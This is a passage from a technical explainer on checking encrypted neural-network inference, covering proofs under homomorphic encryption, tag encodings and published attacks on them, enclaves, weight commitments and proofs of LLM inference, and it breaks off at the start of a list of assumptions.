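The client does the same checks as before, plus the decryptions. The server multiplied ciphertexts only by numbers it knew, but for a squaring layer it would also have to multiply ciphertexts by each other.

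*HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for converting existing proof systems in this way, and proves that the conversion loses almost no soundness. If a server could fool the client with encrypted messages, anyone with the secret key could run that server, decrypt its messages, and use them to fool the verifier of the ordinary, unencrypted proof, which would contradict that proof's soundness.

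### What the server pays

A hundred and one possible challenges are far too few. Aranha and colleagues aim for a field with about 2^256 elements, so that the proof stays secure when the server computes the challenges itself by hashing. An encryption scheme whose messages are 256-bit numbers would be extremely slow. *PPD and Where to find It?*, a set of research notes from 2025, cites a test by the company TACEO with 254-bit messages. The ciphertext modulus needed 1,045 bits and allowed only one multiplication. A Fourier transform of 32,768 numbers took 1,514 seconds instead of 12 milliseconds, about 120,000 times as long, and used nearly all of the server's 100 gigabytes of memory.

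Aranha and colleagues instead keep the messages small and use several ciphertexts to represent each element of the large field. In the 25-element field from earlier, where X² = 2 modulo 5, the element 3 + 4X would take two ciphertexts, one for the 3 and one for the 4. With the prime 65,537, each element of a field of about 2^256 elements takes 16 ciphertexts.

Computing the proof also uses up levels. A random challenge can be as large as the plaintext modulus, so multiplying a ciphertext by it may add nearly as much noise as multiplying two ciphertexts. *HELIOPOLIS* is built around FRI, which tests whether a committed list of numbers comes from a low-degree polynomial. Like BaseFold, FRI stretches the list and then repeatedly halves it. For a polynomial with 2^17 coefficients, the textbook version would use 18 levels to stretch the list and 17 to halve it. Aranha and colleagues estimate that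 this alone would need a 700-bit modulus and ciphertexts of at least 7 megabytes.

Most of those levels are avoidable, because the server knows the challenges in the clear. In the BaseFold example, it folded the list 3, 2, 5, 4 in two rounds, with the challenges 4 and 7, and got 158. It can also multiply the challenges together first and compute

3 + 4 × 2 + 7 × 5 + 28 × 4 = 158,

which uses one level however long the list is. The server does more multiplications this way, because it goes back to the full list in every round. A similar rearrangement reduces the stretching to as few as two levels, although Aranha and colleagues found that about six were needed to match the speed of the textbook version.

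In each round of FRI, the client needs only two numbers, but a ciphertext holds thousands, and decryption time grows with that count. The server can instead extract the two numbers, split them into small digits and repack the digits in a ciphertext with N = 512, which takes about 8 kilobytes. The server does no further computation on this ciphertext, so its modulus can be tiny. Decryption then takes up to 128 times less work.

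Repacking also helps a company keep its weights secret. Without it, a client that decrypts a whole ciphertext sees thousands of intermediate values instead of two, and these values may depend on the weights. The company still has to hide the traces that its computation leaves in the ciphertext's noise.

### Why the client needs its secret key

The server has to fix its messages before it sees the challenges, usually by hashing them. Here it hashes the ciphertexts, which it can do at ordinary speed. Hashing the numbers inside them would mean running the hash function under encryption.

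With this shortcut, only someone with the secret key can check the proof. An auditor without the key could verify the hashes but not the equations, because the numbers in the equations stay encrypted. *PPD and Where to find It?* describes a way around this, in which the client decrypts the numbers that the check needs and publishes them with a proof that it decrypted them correctly. A client that wanted to avoid making proofs then still has to make one, although a smaller one. According to the notes, hashing under encryption is unlikely to be efficient with a standard hash such as SHA-256, but "vaguely feasible" with a hash designed for proof systems.

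A secret-key check also weakens privacy, because the client must decrypt a result before it can reject it as forged, and the server may learn something from whether the client accepts it.

The earlier trick with the diabetes flag also works on the proof. If the server adds the encrypted flag to one of its messages, the check fails only for patients with diabetes. The client never accepts a wrong result, so the proof is still sound, but a server that learns whether the check passed also learns whether the patient has diabetes.

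*Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* accordingly lists proofs about ciphertexts as secure against active attackers, but proofs under encryption as secure only against passive ones. This is a serious limitation, because a server that never deviates from the protocol doesn't need checking. In practice, the client has to hide from the server whether the proof passed, as it would hide its other reactions.

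### From hours to minutes

The first *HELIOPOLIS* prototype, written mostly in Python, took 43 minutes on one thread to run the server's main phase of FRI for a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients, and checking took 0.2 seconds. *PPD and Where to find It?* quotes figures for a later version, which handled 4,096 such polynomials in 5.4 seconds on 32 threads, with checks taking 12.3 milliseconds. These times cover only the low-degree test, and a complete proof also has to connect the committed lists to the circuit.

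Aranha and colleagues also estimate that the FRI test saves the client work only for polynomials with more than about 2^17 coefficients, compared with downloading the whole encrypted polynomial, decrypting it and evaluating it.

(Garg, Goel and Wang proposed FRI on hidden values at about the same time, without an implementation. Aranha and colleagues object that their definition only guarantees the decryption of fresh ciphertexts. A proof needs ciphertexts to decrypt correctly after long sums with large weights, and in practice the noise from these sums is a major obstacle.)

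Later work uses two complete proof systems as baselines. Blind Fractal runs the prover of an existing system, Fractal, under encryption, and Phalanx uses a proof system designed to need fewer levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lasagne*, compare their own scheme with both on a circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million additions and multiplications:

| System | Time to make the proof | Proof size |
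| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind Fractal | 9.26 hours | – |
| Phalanx | 2.27 hours | 61.4 MB |
| *Lasagne*, 16 layers | 6–12 minutes | 30 MB |
| *Lasagne*, 16 layers, 16 slots in use | 4–5 minutes | – |

The *Lasagne* times are for one processor core. They span a range because the server can save time by sending a larger proof. *Lasagne* first estimated the times, then checked the estimates by running a face recognition program.

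The baseline times are given to two decimal places but are not that precise. A paper from early 2025, apparently an earlier version of Phalanx, gave its own time as 3.6 hours and the previous best as 29 hours, according to *PPD and Where to find It?*. The same notes point out that the homomorphic part of the 2024 work on blind proofs was only an estimate. But these differences are too small to explain a reduction from hours to minutes.

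A million gates is enough for a small network. Kun's fraud detector has about 19,000 weights, so one prediction takes roughly 38,000 additions and multiplications, not counting the activations. About 28 predictions would fit in the circuit.

### *Laminate*

*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger computations. It combines GKR, as in the worked example, with BGV or BFV. Other proof systems make the server commit to every intermediate value, which takes a lot of computation under encryption. GKR works back to the inputs layer by layer, so the server can skip those commitments.

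GKR normally needs many rounds, and a naive implementation would use one level per round. *Laminate* adds a constant number of levels regardless of circuit size. The client therefore reserves a fixed part of the modulus for the proof and can use the rest for the network.

*Laminate* also runs both the computation and the prover on packed ciphertexts. A server that has packed thousands of numbers into each ciphertext would lose most of its speed if it had to unpack them to make a proof. An extra variant covers what Peshawaria and colleagues call laned circuits, in which each slot runs its own copy of the same circuit and the copies never interact. A hospital that put one patient's data in each slot would have such a circuit. The diagonal method for matrix products would not qualify, because it rotates values between slots.

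The scheme was measured on circuits with 2^34 (about 17 billion) gates, roughly the number of additions and multiplications needed to process one token in a language model with 8 billion weights, excluding the activation functions. One variant takes 21 to 33 times as long as the encrypted computation without a proof, and its proofs are 52 to 54 megabytes. Another takes 10 to 14 times as long but has larger proofs.

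This is a far smaller overhead than that of Groth16 or the CRYPTO 2025 range proofs, which took thousands of times as long as the ciphertext operations they covered, or more. (Those proofs don't need the secret key, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

Peshawaria and colleagues report that the client does much less work than it would to evaluate the circuit itself, but they count only computation and leave out the download. At 100 megabits per second, downloading 53 megabytes takes a little over 4 seconds. An ordinary processor core might do 17 billion modular operations in 10 or 20 seconds, so the client saves time, but less than the computation alone suggests.

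### The soundness bug

The first version of *Laminate* appeared in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues disclosed that earlier versions were unsound and described a concrete attack on them. The bug was in transcript packing, in which the server shortens the proof by combining many GKR messages into a few ciphertexts. A GKR message is only a few numbers, while a BFV ciphertext has room for thousands, so sending each message in its own ciphertext would waste most of the space.

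Packing is delicate because the server must fix each message before it sees the next challenge, but it can pack all the messages together only after the last challenge. The client must be sure that the packed ciphertexts contain the numbers the server fixed earlier, and malformed ciphertexts can cause a mismatch.

The exact BFV toy example illustrates the general problem, though it doesn't reconstruct the published attack. An honest ciphertext decrypts to a multiple of 100,000 plus a tiny error, which the client removes by rounding. A dishonest server can send a ciphertext that decrypts to 140,000, which rounds to 1. Adding the ciphertext to itself gives 280,000, which rounds to 3 instead of 2. The ciphertext's value therefore depends on what the server later does with it, but soundness proofs assume that a message has one value from the moment the server sends it.

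Peshawaria and colleagues repaired the scheme with a randomized test that the ciphertexts are well formed. The test adds λ ciphertexts to the proof, where λ is the security parameter, typically 128. One would expect that number from a test on random subsets. Suppose the server sends two bad ciphertexts whose errors, 40,000 and −40,000, cancel in the total. A random subset has a one-half chance of containing exactly one of them, which makes the error in its sum visibly large. If the client tests 128 random subsets, the cheating goes undetected with probability 2^(−128).

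The repair did not change the estimated running times or the number of levels, but the proof sizes reported before it were too small. A revision had added security proofs for the schemes less than four weeks before the disclosure. Before a hospital relies on a proof system, people need to have tried to break it as well as proved it secure.

Until October 2026, all of *Laminate*'s performance figures were estimates that Peshawaria and colleagues had built from timings of single operations. A revision on 21 October added a C++ implementation and replaced the estimates of server time, proof size and client time with measurements. The overheads of 10 to 33 times and the 52 to 54 megabytes come from this version. It also calculates the soundness of the whole chain, including GKR, the polynomial commitments, the packing and the hashing of challenges.

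### Why CKKS doesn't fit

All these schemes require decryption to return exactly the number that was encrypted. CKKS decryption is always approximate, even for a fresh ciphertext, so Aranha and colleagues exclude it. Cascudo and colleagues' comparison of approaches also lists proofs under encryption as efficient for key switching and bootstrapping but unavailable for CKKS.

With CKKS, the client in the worked example might decrypt 6.002 and 13.999 in the first message, and 26.001 as the result. The line's values at 0 and 1 then add up to 26.003 instead of 26.001, so the client has to allow some tolerance.

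The random check doesn't work if it has to accept small errors. Modulo 101, a random challenge turns an error of 1 into any number with about the same probability, so the error is unlikely to stay small. With real numbers and small challenges, a small deliberate error stays small and passes. Large challenges would magnify it, but they would magnify the error in an honest computation just as much, since a challenge of a million turns 0.001 into 1,000.

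Most encrypted networks, including Bel-0, run in CKKS, so none of the timings above apply to them directly. To use a proof under encryption, a company would have to rebuild its network for an exact scheme, with whole-number weights and polynomial activations.

Without efficient rounding, the numbers grow with every layer. Take a network with the fraud detector's shape, 8-bit inputs and weights, and squaring as the activation. The weighted sums in the first layer need up to 23 bits, and their squares need up to 46. In the second layer, the sums need up to 61 bits and the squares up to 122, and the output needs about 136. The plaintext primes that Aranha and colleagues consider have only 16 to 50 bits. The server could run the network modulo three 50-bit primes and let the client combine the results, but it would need a separate proof for each prime.

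Rounding between layers would stop the growth, and ReLU would avoid the squares, but the proof would then need helper values such as quotients, bits or lookup counts. An ordinary prover computes these from unencrypted data. Here the server has to compute them from ciphertexts, and *PPD and Where to find It?* warns that this step could be its own problem. For example, to count how often each table entry occurs, the server would have to compare every encrypted number with every entry.

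The method therefore suits networks with few layers and squared activations, and works best on many records at once. A company that wants to keep an existing CKKS network has to prove instead that the operations on the ciphertexts were done correctly.

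## Checks without a general proof: authentication codes, hidden test values and secure hardware

Producing a general proof usually takes the server at least ten times as long as the encrypted computation itself. Checking the server takes much less computation if the client accepts an extra assumption, for example that a chip works as its maker promises or that two companies won't collude. Each check is reliable only if its assumption holds, and some of these assumptions have turned out to be false.

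### Tags that survive the computation

A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. A homomorphic code lets the server combine the tags of the inputs into a valid tag for the output. If the client tags the ciphertexts, the tags must stay valid through key switching and rounding, and the one implemented scheme of this kind that Viand and colleagues list allows only a single multiplication. If the client instead tags the plaintext and encrypts both, key switching and bootstrapping do not invalidate the tag, because they do not change the encrypted values.

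Chatel and colleagues built two such encodings into a software library called VERITAS. The examples below again use weights 3 and 5, inputs 2 and 4, and arithmetic modulo 101.

In the replicated encoding, the client spreads each input over several slots. Half of them hold copies of the input. The other half, in secret positions, hold random test values. Here the client uses four slots and hides its test values in slots 2 and 3:

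| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First input | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Second input | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Result | 26 | 36 | 33 | 26 |

The server does the same arithmetic in every slot. The client has already computed 36 and 33 from its test values, so it checks those two slots and that slots 1 and 4 agree. To turn 26 into 36 undetected, the server must add 10 in slots 1 and 4 and nowhere else. There are six ways to pick two slots out of four, so a blind guess succeeds one time in six. With 64 slots and 32 test values, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways, and the probability falls to about 2^(−61).

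The polynomial encoding uses a secret point instead of secret positions, say 10. For each input, the client picks a random test value and draws the line that passes through the input at 0 and the test value at 10. With test values 32 and 54, the lines are 2 + 3X and 4 + 5X. The client encrypts their coefficients, and the server computes

3·(2 + 3X) + 5·(4 + 5X) = 26 + 34X.

The constant term is the result. At X = 10 the line gives 366, which matches 3 × 32 + 5 × 54. If the server changes 26 to 36, the value becomes 376 and the client rejects it. To hide the change, the server would have to add 10 − X instead of 10, which requires knowing the secret point. With a 56-bit prime and one squaring, the result has degree 2, so a false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two points. A forgery made without knowing the secret point succeeds with probability about 2^(−55).

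### What the encodings cost

Chatel and colleagues measured both encodings with BFV on one processor thread. One test computed a genetic risk score from 32,768 DNA markers. Another searched an encrypted list of 512 web addresses, which takes seven multiplications in sequence.

| | No check | Replicated | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score, client encrypts | 0.13 s | 9.2 s | 0.4 s |
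| Risk score, upload | 6.3 MB | 404 MB | 13 MB |
| Risk score, server computes | 1.9 s | 22 s | 6 s |
| Risk score, client decrypts and checks | 0.04 s | 0.12 s | 0.16 s |
| Search, server computes | 30 s | 1,500 s | 2,500 s |

The replicated encoding adds a lot of overhead when the client's ciphertexts are already full, because it uses 64 slots for every number. In a small digit classifier with a convolution, a squaring and one further layer, the ciphertexts had unused slots, and the encoding added almost nothing to the server's 13-second running time.

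The polynomial encoding becomes less efficient with depth because each squaring doubles the degree. After seven squarings, the result has 129 coefficients, each in its own ciphertext. The client can decrypt the highest coefficients during the computation and fold them into the lower ones, which reduced the server's time in the search from 2,500 to 120 seconds, but the client then has to stay online.

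These timings leave out the preparation of the test answers. The replicated encoding with 64 slots requires someone to run the unencrypted network on 32 sets of test values per record, and the polynomial encoding requires one set. A client that does this itself could have run the network on its own data with less effort. The encodings therefore make sense mainly when a party that doesn't collude with the server can do this work, or when the client checking the result doesn't have all the data, as when several hospitals pool their records.

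### Forging a tag without knowing the secret

*Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, ASIACRYPT 2025) breaks both encodings. In the attack on the replicated encoding, the server extracts the secret in encrypted form and uses it without reading it.

A simple version works on the example above. Modulo 101, the expression 1 − (a − b)^100 is 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise. The server uses it to compare every slot of the first input, (2, 7, 1, 2), with every other slot. Only slots 1 and 4 match, so counting each slot's matches gives an encryption of (1, 0, 0, 1). The server multiplies this by 10 and adds it to the result, which becomes (36, 36, 33, 36). The test values are correct and the copies agree, so the client accepts 36.

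Chatel and colleagues' security argument depends on the server being unable to tell copies from test values. The server can't tell them apart, but FHE lets it compute on encrypted values without seeing them.

To attack the polynomial encoding, the server replaces the agreed function with one that gives the right results on the test values and wrong results on the client's data. Cheon and Jang report that with fully homomorphic encryption both attacks always succeed, in time that grows linearly. They also attacked a related protocol that used hidden test values and was supposed to offer 80-bit security. They found that it offers at most 10 bits, so a forgery succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

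The simple version of the attack needs many levels. With the prime 65,537, a comparison takes 16 squarings in sequence. A client could stop this version by providing only a few levels and no bootstrapping keys, but then the server couldn't run a deep network either.

Even without such comparisons, a server can find the test positions if the client reveals whether it accepts each result, which Chatel and colleagues require it to hide. The server swaps two slots and sees how the client responds. If both slots hold copies, the swap changes nothing and the client accepts; otherwise the client rejects. With 64 slots, the server needs fewer than a hundred requests on average to find all the test positions, and it can then forge results for as long as the client keeps the same key.

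### The blind hash

*vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) adapts a checksum that programmers of large computers use to catch hardware faults in matrix products. The client wants the server to multiply a matrix A by a weight matrix B. The client picks a secret vector h, computes the weighted sum hA of the rows of A, and encrypts it as an extra row of A.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and h = (5, 7), then the extra row is 5·(1, 2) + 7·(3, 4) = (26, 38). An honest server returns the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and (396, 460) for the extra row. The client computes 5·(19, 22) + 7·(43, 50) and also gets (396, 460). If the server had added 1 to the 19, the client would have got 401 instead of 396.

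This adds very little to the server's computing time. In a test with matrices of size 64, the server took 2,124 milliseconds instead of 2,078. The method also works with CKKS, BFV and BGV without changes to the encryption.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the blind hash, and Lou and colleagues argue for its security only informally. They say it exposes a server that computes a different function, but it doesn't catch one that uses the wrong matrix for every row. Suppose the server replaces the second row of B with zeros, so that it ignores every patient's second input. It returns (5, 6) and (15, 18), and (130, 156) for the extra row. The client computes 5·(5, 6) + 7·(15, 18) = (130, 156) and accepts. The check passes for any matrix, because it only tests whether the server multiplied all the rows by the same one.

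Lou and colleagues also suggest choosing powers of two for h to speed up the client. Only 16 of the 16-bit numbers are powers of two, so a server that adds 1 to a result and guesses the matching change to the extra row would go undetected about one time in 16.

The same group identified part of the problem in *DataSeal* (Santriaji, Xue and colleagues, 2024). A server can multiply everything by a constant without failing the check, which they call its only vulnerability. To fix this, they add a second extra row, equal to the first extra row multiplied by a secret number, say 3. The client works out in advance what this "golden" row should become, here 3·(396, 460) = (1188, 1380). But the server knows which row is which, so it can pass both checks by using the true B for the golden row and the false B for everything else.

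A client that knows B can run a better check without sending any extra rows. It computes (26, 38)·B = (396, 460) itself and compares this with 5 times the first returned row plus 7 times the second. For the false result, that sum is (130, 156), so the client rejects it. Freivalds proposed this test for ordinary matrix products in 1977. For large matrices it takes far less computation than the product, and with random weights modulo 65,537, a wrong result passes with probability at most 1 in 65,537. The server cannot compute with h, because h never leaves the client, even in encrypted form.

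Weighted sums don't work as checksums for an activation function such as squaring, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. For squaring layers, Santriaji and colleagues use the product of each column instead. But swapping two numbers in a column doesn't change their product, so this checksum alone wouldn't reveal that the server had swapped two patients' results. *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) found significant gaps in both the theory and the practical use of verifiable FHE, and checksums are a clear example.

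### FHE inside an enclave

The server can also run the FHE software in a secure enclave, whose hardware signs a certificate identifying the program that produced the output (the attestation mentioned earlier). An attacker who sees into the enclave finds only ciphertexts, so the client relies on the hardware for integrity but not for confidentiality.

An enclave can run any program, so this works with CKKS, bootstrapping and secret weights, and Viand and colleagues note that existing FHE software needs few or no changes. But FHE is a poor match for the hardware, because its ciphertexts and evaluation keys are huge and the enclave encrypts them again in memory, which adds nothing to their secrecy. Santriaji and colleagues found that an AMD enclave made FHE nearly twice as slow. Lou and colleagues, in the earlier test with matrices of size 64, measured a slowdown of 21.6 times with the same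 AMD technology, so the slowdown appears to depend heavily on the setup.

Attacks limit what the certificate is worth:

- Rowhammer flips bits in memory by reading neighbouring rows over and over. Santriaji and colleagues point out that AMD's enclaves and Intel's current server version lack the integrity tree, a structure of checksums with which an older Intel version detected changes in memory.
- Foreshadow, published in 2018, extracted the signing keys of Intel enclaves. Anyone who has such a key can run any program and certify it as the right one.
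- TEE.fail, published in October 2025, recovered signing keys from newer Intel servers by tapping the wires between processor and memory. This takes physical access, which the server's owner has.
- Faults can also strike specialised FHE hardware. Mankali, Nabeel and colleagues, in *GlitchFHE*, studied attackers who inject them to change the encrypted data during the computation.

In 2023, Viand and colleagues wrote that the certificates had so far mostly resisted practical attacks. This is no longer safe to assume when the attacker owns the server, though an enclave still stops an intruder who breaks in over the network.

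### A second server, or a few test records

The client can send the same ciphertexts to two companies and compare the encrypted answers bit by bit, since the same sequence of operations gives identical ciphertexts even in CKKS. Both companies also need the same weights, rounded the same way. If they add random noise to hide the network, they have to generate it from a shared seed.

If the two servers' answers differ, the client can find out which server is wrong without repeating the whole job. It asks both for a hash of their intermediate results halfway through. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The client then halves that part in the same way. For a million operations, about 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single operation, which the client can compute itself.

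The total work doubles, which is still far less than a general proof takes. But the network's owner has to give its weights to a second company, and the client has to trust the two companies not to collude.

Spot checks need only one server. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 records a night and mixes in 20 made-up ones whose correct results it knows, and the server can't tell them apart. If the server falsifies 200 of the 1,020 results at random, it has about a 1% chance of going undetected. If it falsifies only one, the chance is 98%, so spot checks do little against a server that targets a particular patient.

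Packing helps here because a server that runs a smaller network on a full ciphertext also runs it on the test records inside. But the hospital needs new test records every night. Otherwise, a server that keeps yesterday's ciphertexts can compare them with today's under encryption, as in the attack on the replicated encoding, and falsify only the results for records that don't recur.

### How the checks compare

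| Check | Extra assumption | Who can check | Can a visible rejection leak data? | Works with CKKS | Works with bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replicated or polynomial encoding | the server can't use the hidden secret | holder of the secret | yes | no | yes, but so do the forgeries |
| Blind hash | the server uses the agreed matrix | holder of the secret | yes | yes | yes, but not with activations |
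| Freivalds' test | the client knows the matrix | client | yes | with a tolerance | yes, but not with activations |
| Enclave | the chip resists its owner | anyone | no | yes | yes |
| Two servers | they don't collude | anyone | no | yes | yes |
| Spot checks | cheating is frequent | client | yes | with a tolerance | yes |

If the client has to decrypt a result before checking it, rejecting the result can leak data, as with the diabetes flag. With an enclave or a second server, the client can check the result before decrypting it.

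For a deep CKKS network such as Bel-0, this leaves the enclave and the second server as the practical ways to check every result. If both methods are used together, with two companies running the network in enclaves from different chip makers, a forged result is accepted only if both companies cheat in the same way and both enclaves fail.

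## Tying the proof to a particular network

A proof of correct evaluation helps the hospital only if it is about the right network. A company that can choose new weights for every request can prove any answer it likes. To prevent this, the server commits to its weights once, before the first request, and proves that it computed every answer with the committed weights.

The polynomial commitments described earlier can tie the proof to a particular network. In the GKR example, the weights 3 and 5 lay on the line 3 + 2A, and the client needed the line's value at A = 4, its last challenge. With a commitment, the server supplies that value, 11, and proves that it matches the published digest. If the server used the weights 3 and 6 for one patient, its line would be 3 + 3A and the check would need the value 15, but the commitment only opens to 11.

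The weights alone don't determine the network. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed on unencrypted text, which includes a digest of every constant other than the weights, such as shifts and lookup tables. For an encrypted network, the company would also have to fix the coefficients of the activation polynomials and the order of the homomorphic operations. Otherwise the server could replace a ReLU polynomial with zero.

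The figures in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of how a model was trained, imply that committing to a model with 13 billion weights takes about half an hour. The proof for a 512-token text took 131 seconds. But the company makes a new commitment only when it changes the network.

### Who vouches for the weights

In Solberg's design, a registry publishes the digest with the model. If the weights are public, nobody has to trust the registry, because anyone can download the weights, round them with the published program, recompute the digest and compare it with the published one. The client must not get the digest from the server, which could supply one for a different model.

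If the weights are secret, outsiders can't make this comparison. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that such a proof ties the answer to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. The hospital then knows only that the company used the same weights every time.

That is still useful if someone has examined the network behind the digest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves users a biased one. An auditor could test the committed network and publish its digest with the results, and the hospital could check its proofs against the same digest. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor instead of the server.

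A user who trusts the developer but worries that someone else might swap the model can take the digest from the developer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a different model to save money.

### What the client can learn about secret weights

The hospital can learn about the network from the results. The readmission formula has three unknown numbers, and three well-chosen patients are enough to find them. If the hospital sees the scores before the sigmoid, inputs of (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 10) give −3, 0 and 1, so the constant is −3 and the weights are 0.03 and 0.4. Applying the sigmoid doesn't protect these numbers, because the hospital can invert it. Larger networks take many more queries, but encryption can't hide what the hospital can work out from the answers. The company can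 only limit the number of queries or round the answers.

The returned ciphertext can reveal more than the answer. Suppose the client encrypts the inputs 2 and 4 with noise 1 and −2, and the server applies its secret weights w₁ and w₂. The client decrypts 26 with noise −7. It chose the original noise, so it has two equations:

2w₁ + 4w₂ = 26

w₁ − 2w₂ = −7.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 5. The result alone would have given only the first equation.

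A scheme has circuit privacy if the client learns nothing from the returned ciphertext except the result. More precisely, someone who knew only the result and the client's keys could produce a ciphertext that looks the same. To achieve this, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero with much larger noise. If that noise is a random number between minus a trillion and a trillion, it hides the −7. The fresh encryption also masks the other half of the ciphertext, which is a weighted sum of polynomials the client knows.

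Noise of that size requires about 40 extra bits of modulus, or roughly one prime. In CKKS it also reduces accuracy, as noise flooding does. The argument depends on the client's ciphertexts being well formed, since a client could deliberately encrypt with enormous noise.

The server must then also prove that the noise it added is small, because noise as large as the scaling factor Δ would turn 26 into 27. This takes another slow range check.

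### Hiding the weights in the proof

The proof can also leak the weights. If one proof opens the weight commitment at 4 and the next at 6, the client learns that the committed line passes through (4, 11) and (6, 15). Those two points determine the line, and its values at 0 and 1 are the weights.

Real commitments have millions of entries, so recovering the weights takes longer. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals 153 random entries in every column of the stretched weight table, and half of a column is enough to reconstruct the rest. By his calculation, clients who pooled about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. A service answering 100 requests an hour would issue that many in about eight days. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for open-weight models.

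A proof is zero-knowledge if the client could have written an equally convincing-looking record by itself, without the weights. It therefore learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. A server can achieve this by adding random masks. In the example, it could commit to

3 + 2A + 20·A(A − 1)

instead of 3 + 2A. The values at 0 and 1 are still 3 and 5, but the value at 4 is now 251, or 49 modulo 101. A client that doesn't know the 20 learns nothing about the weights from the 49, as long as challenges of 0 and 1 are excluded.

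With a second opening, the client could eliminate the 20 and get an equation for the weights, so the server needs one mask for every opening it will ever make. This limits how long the server can use a commitment. According to Solberg, the weight commitment in Anthropic's system, FlashProve, serves at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the limit by checking the openings inside a further zero-knowledge proof, so the client never sees the opened values.

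Zero knowledge need not account for most of the proving time. Solberg estimates that FlashProve, with zero knowledge, takes about as long per token and active weight as his own proofs of ordinary dense models without zero knowledge, though FlashProve handles shorter texts.

Circuit privacy and zero knowledge can both be added to encrypted inference, but neither hides the network's shape. The client chooses how many levels its ciphertexts have and makes a key for each rotation distance, so it can guess the depth and the packing. The proof usually reveals the layers too, since the client needs them to check it. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides the layers by splitting the network into small matrix operations, proving each one, and using a second proof to show that those proofs fit together. This would remove the leak from the proof, but the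 client's keys would still give it information about the network's shape.

### Proofs of unencrypted inference

If the server may read the data, it can prove the network's ordinary arithmetic without also having to prove key switching. These proofs have improved quickly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that every token of an answer was computed correctly. It handles about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and the client checks the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. With the work spread over several machines, it reaches up to 1,855 tokens per minute.

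A server can save work by proving the answer after it is written. It runs the network 100 times to write 100 tokens, but it can prove them by running the network once over the finished text and showing that each token was the right one to follow those before it.

These speeds depend heavily on the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads and took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, or about 9 tokens per minute. Proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4, so much of the time doesn't depend on length, and short texts give fewer tokens per minute.

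Larger models are now within reach:

- Solberg proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is 44 tokens per second and 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds.
- FlashProve covers Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg gives its speed as about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, though, it checks only one generated token per proof. Song puts the overhead at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the same text.
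- noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* relays 53 tokens per second from the company Attestable, for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. As of August 2026 the company had not named its proof system.

Solberg and Anthropic's team prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, because floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the batch. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Encrypted inference already uses exact whole-number operations on its ciphertexts, so it doesn't need this step.

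### Checking only a sample

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the server's work from minutes to milliseconds by having the client check a few neurons. The server commits to every activation in the network. The client picks a random output neuron and recomputes it from its inputs and the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the first layer.

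If the server claims 36 instead of 26 for the sum 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, the recomputed sum won't match. The server can make it match by falsifying an input to the sum, but that input must then match the numbers it was computed from, and so on back to the client's data, which the server can't change.

The client follows only one input per layer, though, so a random path probably misses a single false neuron out of 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim only "other-model soundness", meaning that the client notices if the server used a model that behaves very differently. Several natural ways of faking the activations failed in tests on ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B, but these experiments are not a proof. The method also reveals weights and activations to the client.

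Song's system samples whole blocks of the computation and hides the weights. With the default settings, a server can skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. If half of the work is wrong, one random sample finds an error with probability one half, so 105 samples miss it with probability 2^(−105). Song uses 105 samples because a server that computes its own challenges may try 2^64 times. Lowering the threshold from one half to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times slower.

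These guarantees may be enough to stop a company from saving money with a cheaper model. They suit encrypted inference less well, because a malicious server can steal data by changing very little of the computation. Multiplying the prediction by the diabetes flag, for example, adds only one operation, which is far below any threshold of this kind.

### An estimate for an encrypted network

ResNet-20 shows how far proofs about ciphertexts are from a realistic network. The compiler by Ebel and colleagues ran it in 618 seconds with 836 rotations. The 836 can't include the bootstraps, which need more than that on their own, so the count of key switches is roughly:

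| Operation | Key switches |
| --- | --- |
| Rotations in the convolutions | 836 |
| Ciphertext products in 19 ReLU layers, 25 each | 475 |
| Rotations in 38 bootstraps, 78 each | 2,964 |
| Total | 4,275 |

For the 2025 proof system, Cascudo and colleagues give 25 seconds of range proofs per ciphertext multiplication on 48 threads. Then

4,275 × 25 s = 106,875 s,

or about 30 hours, which is 173 times as long as the inference.

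This rests on several assumptions:

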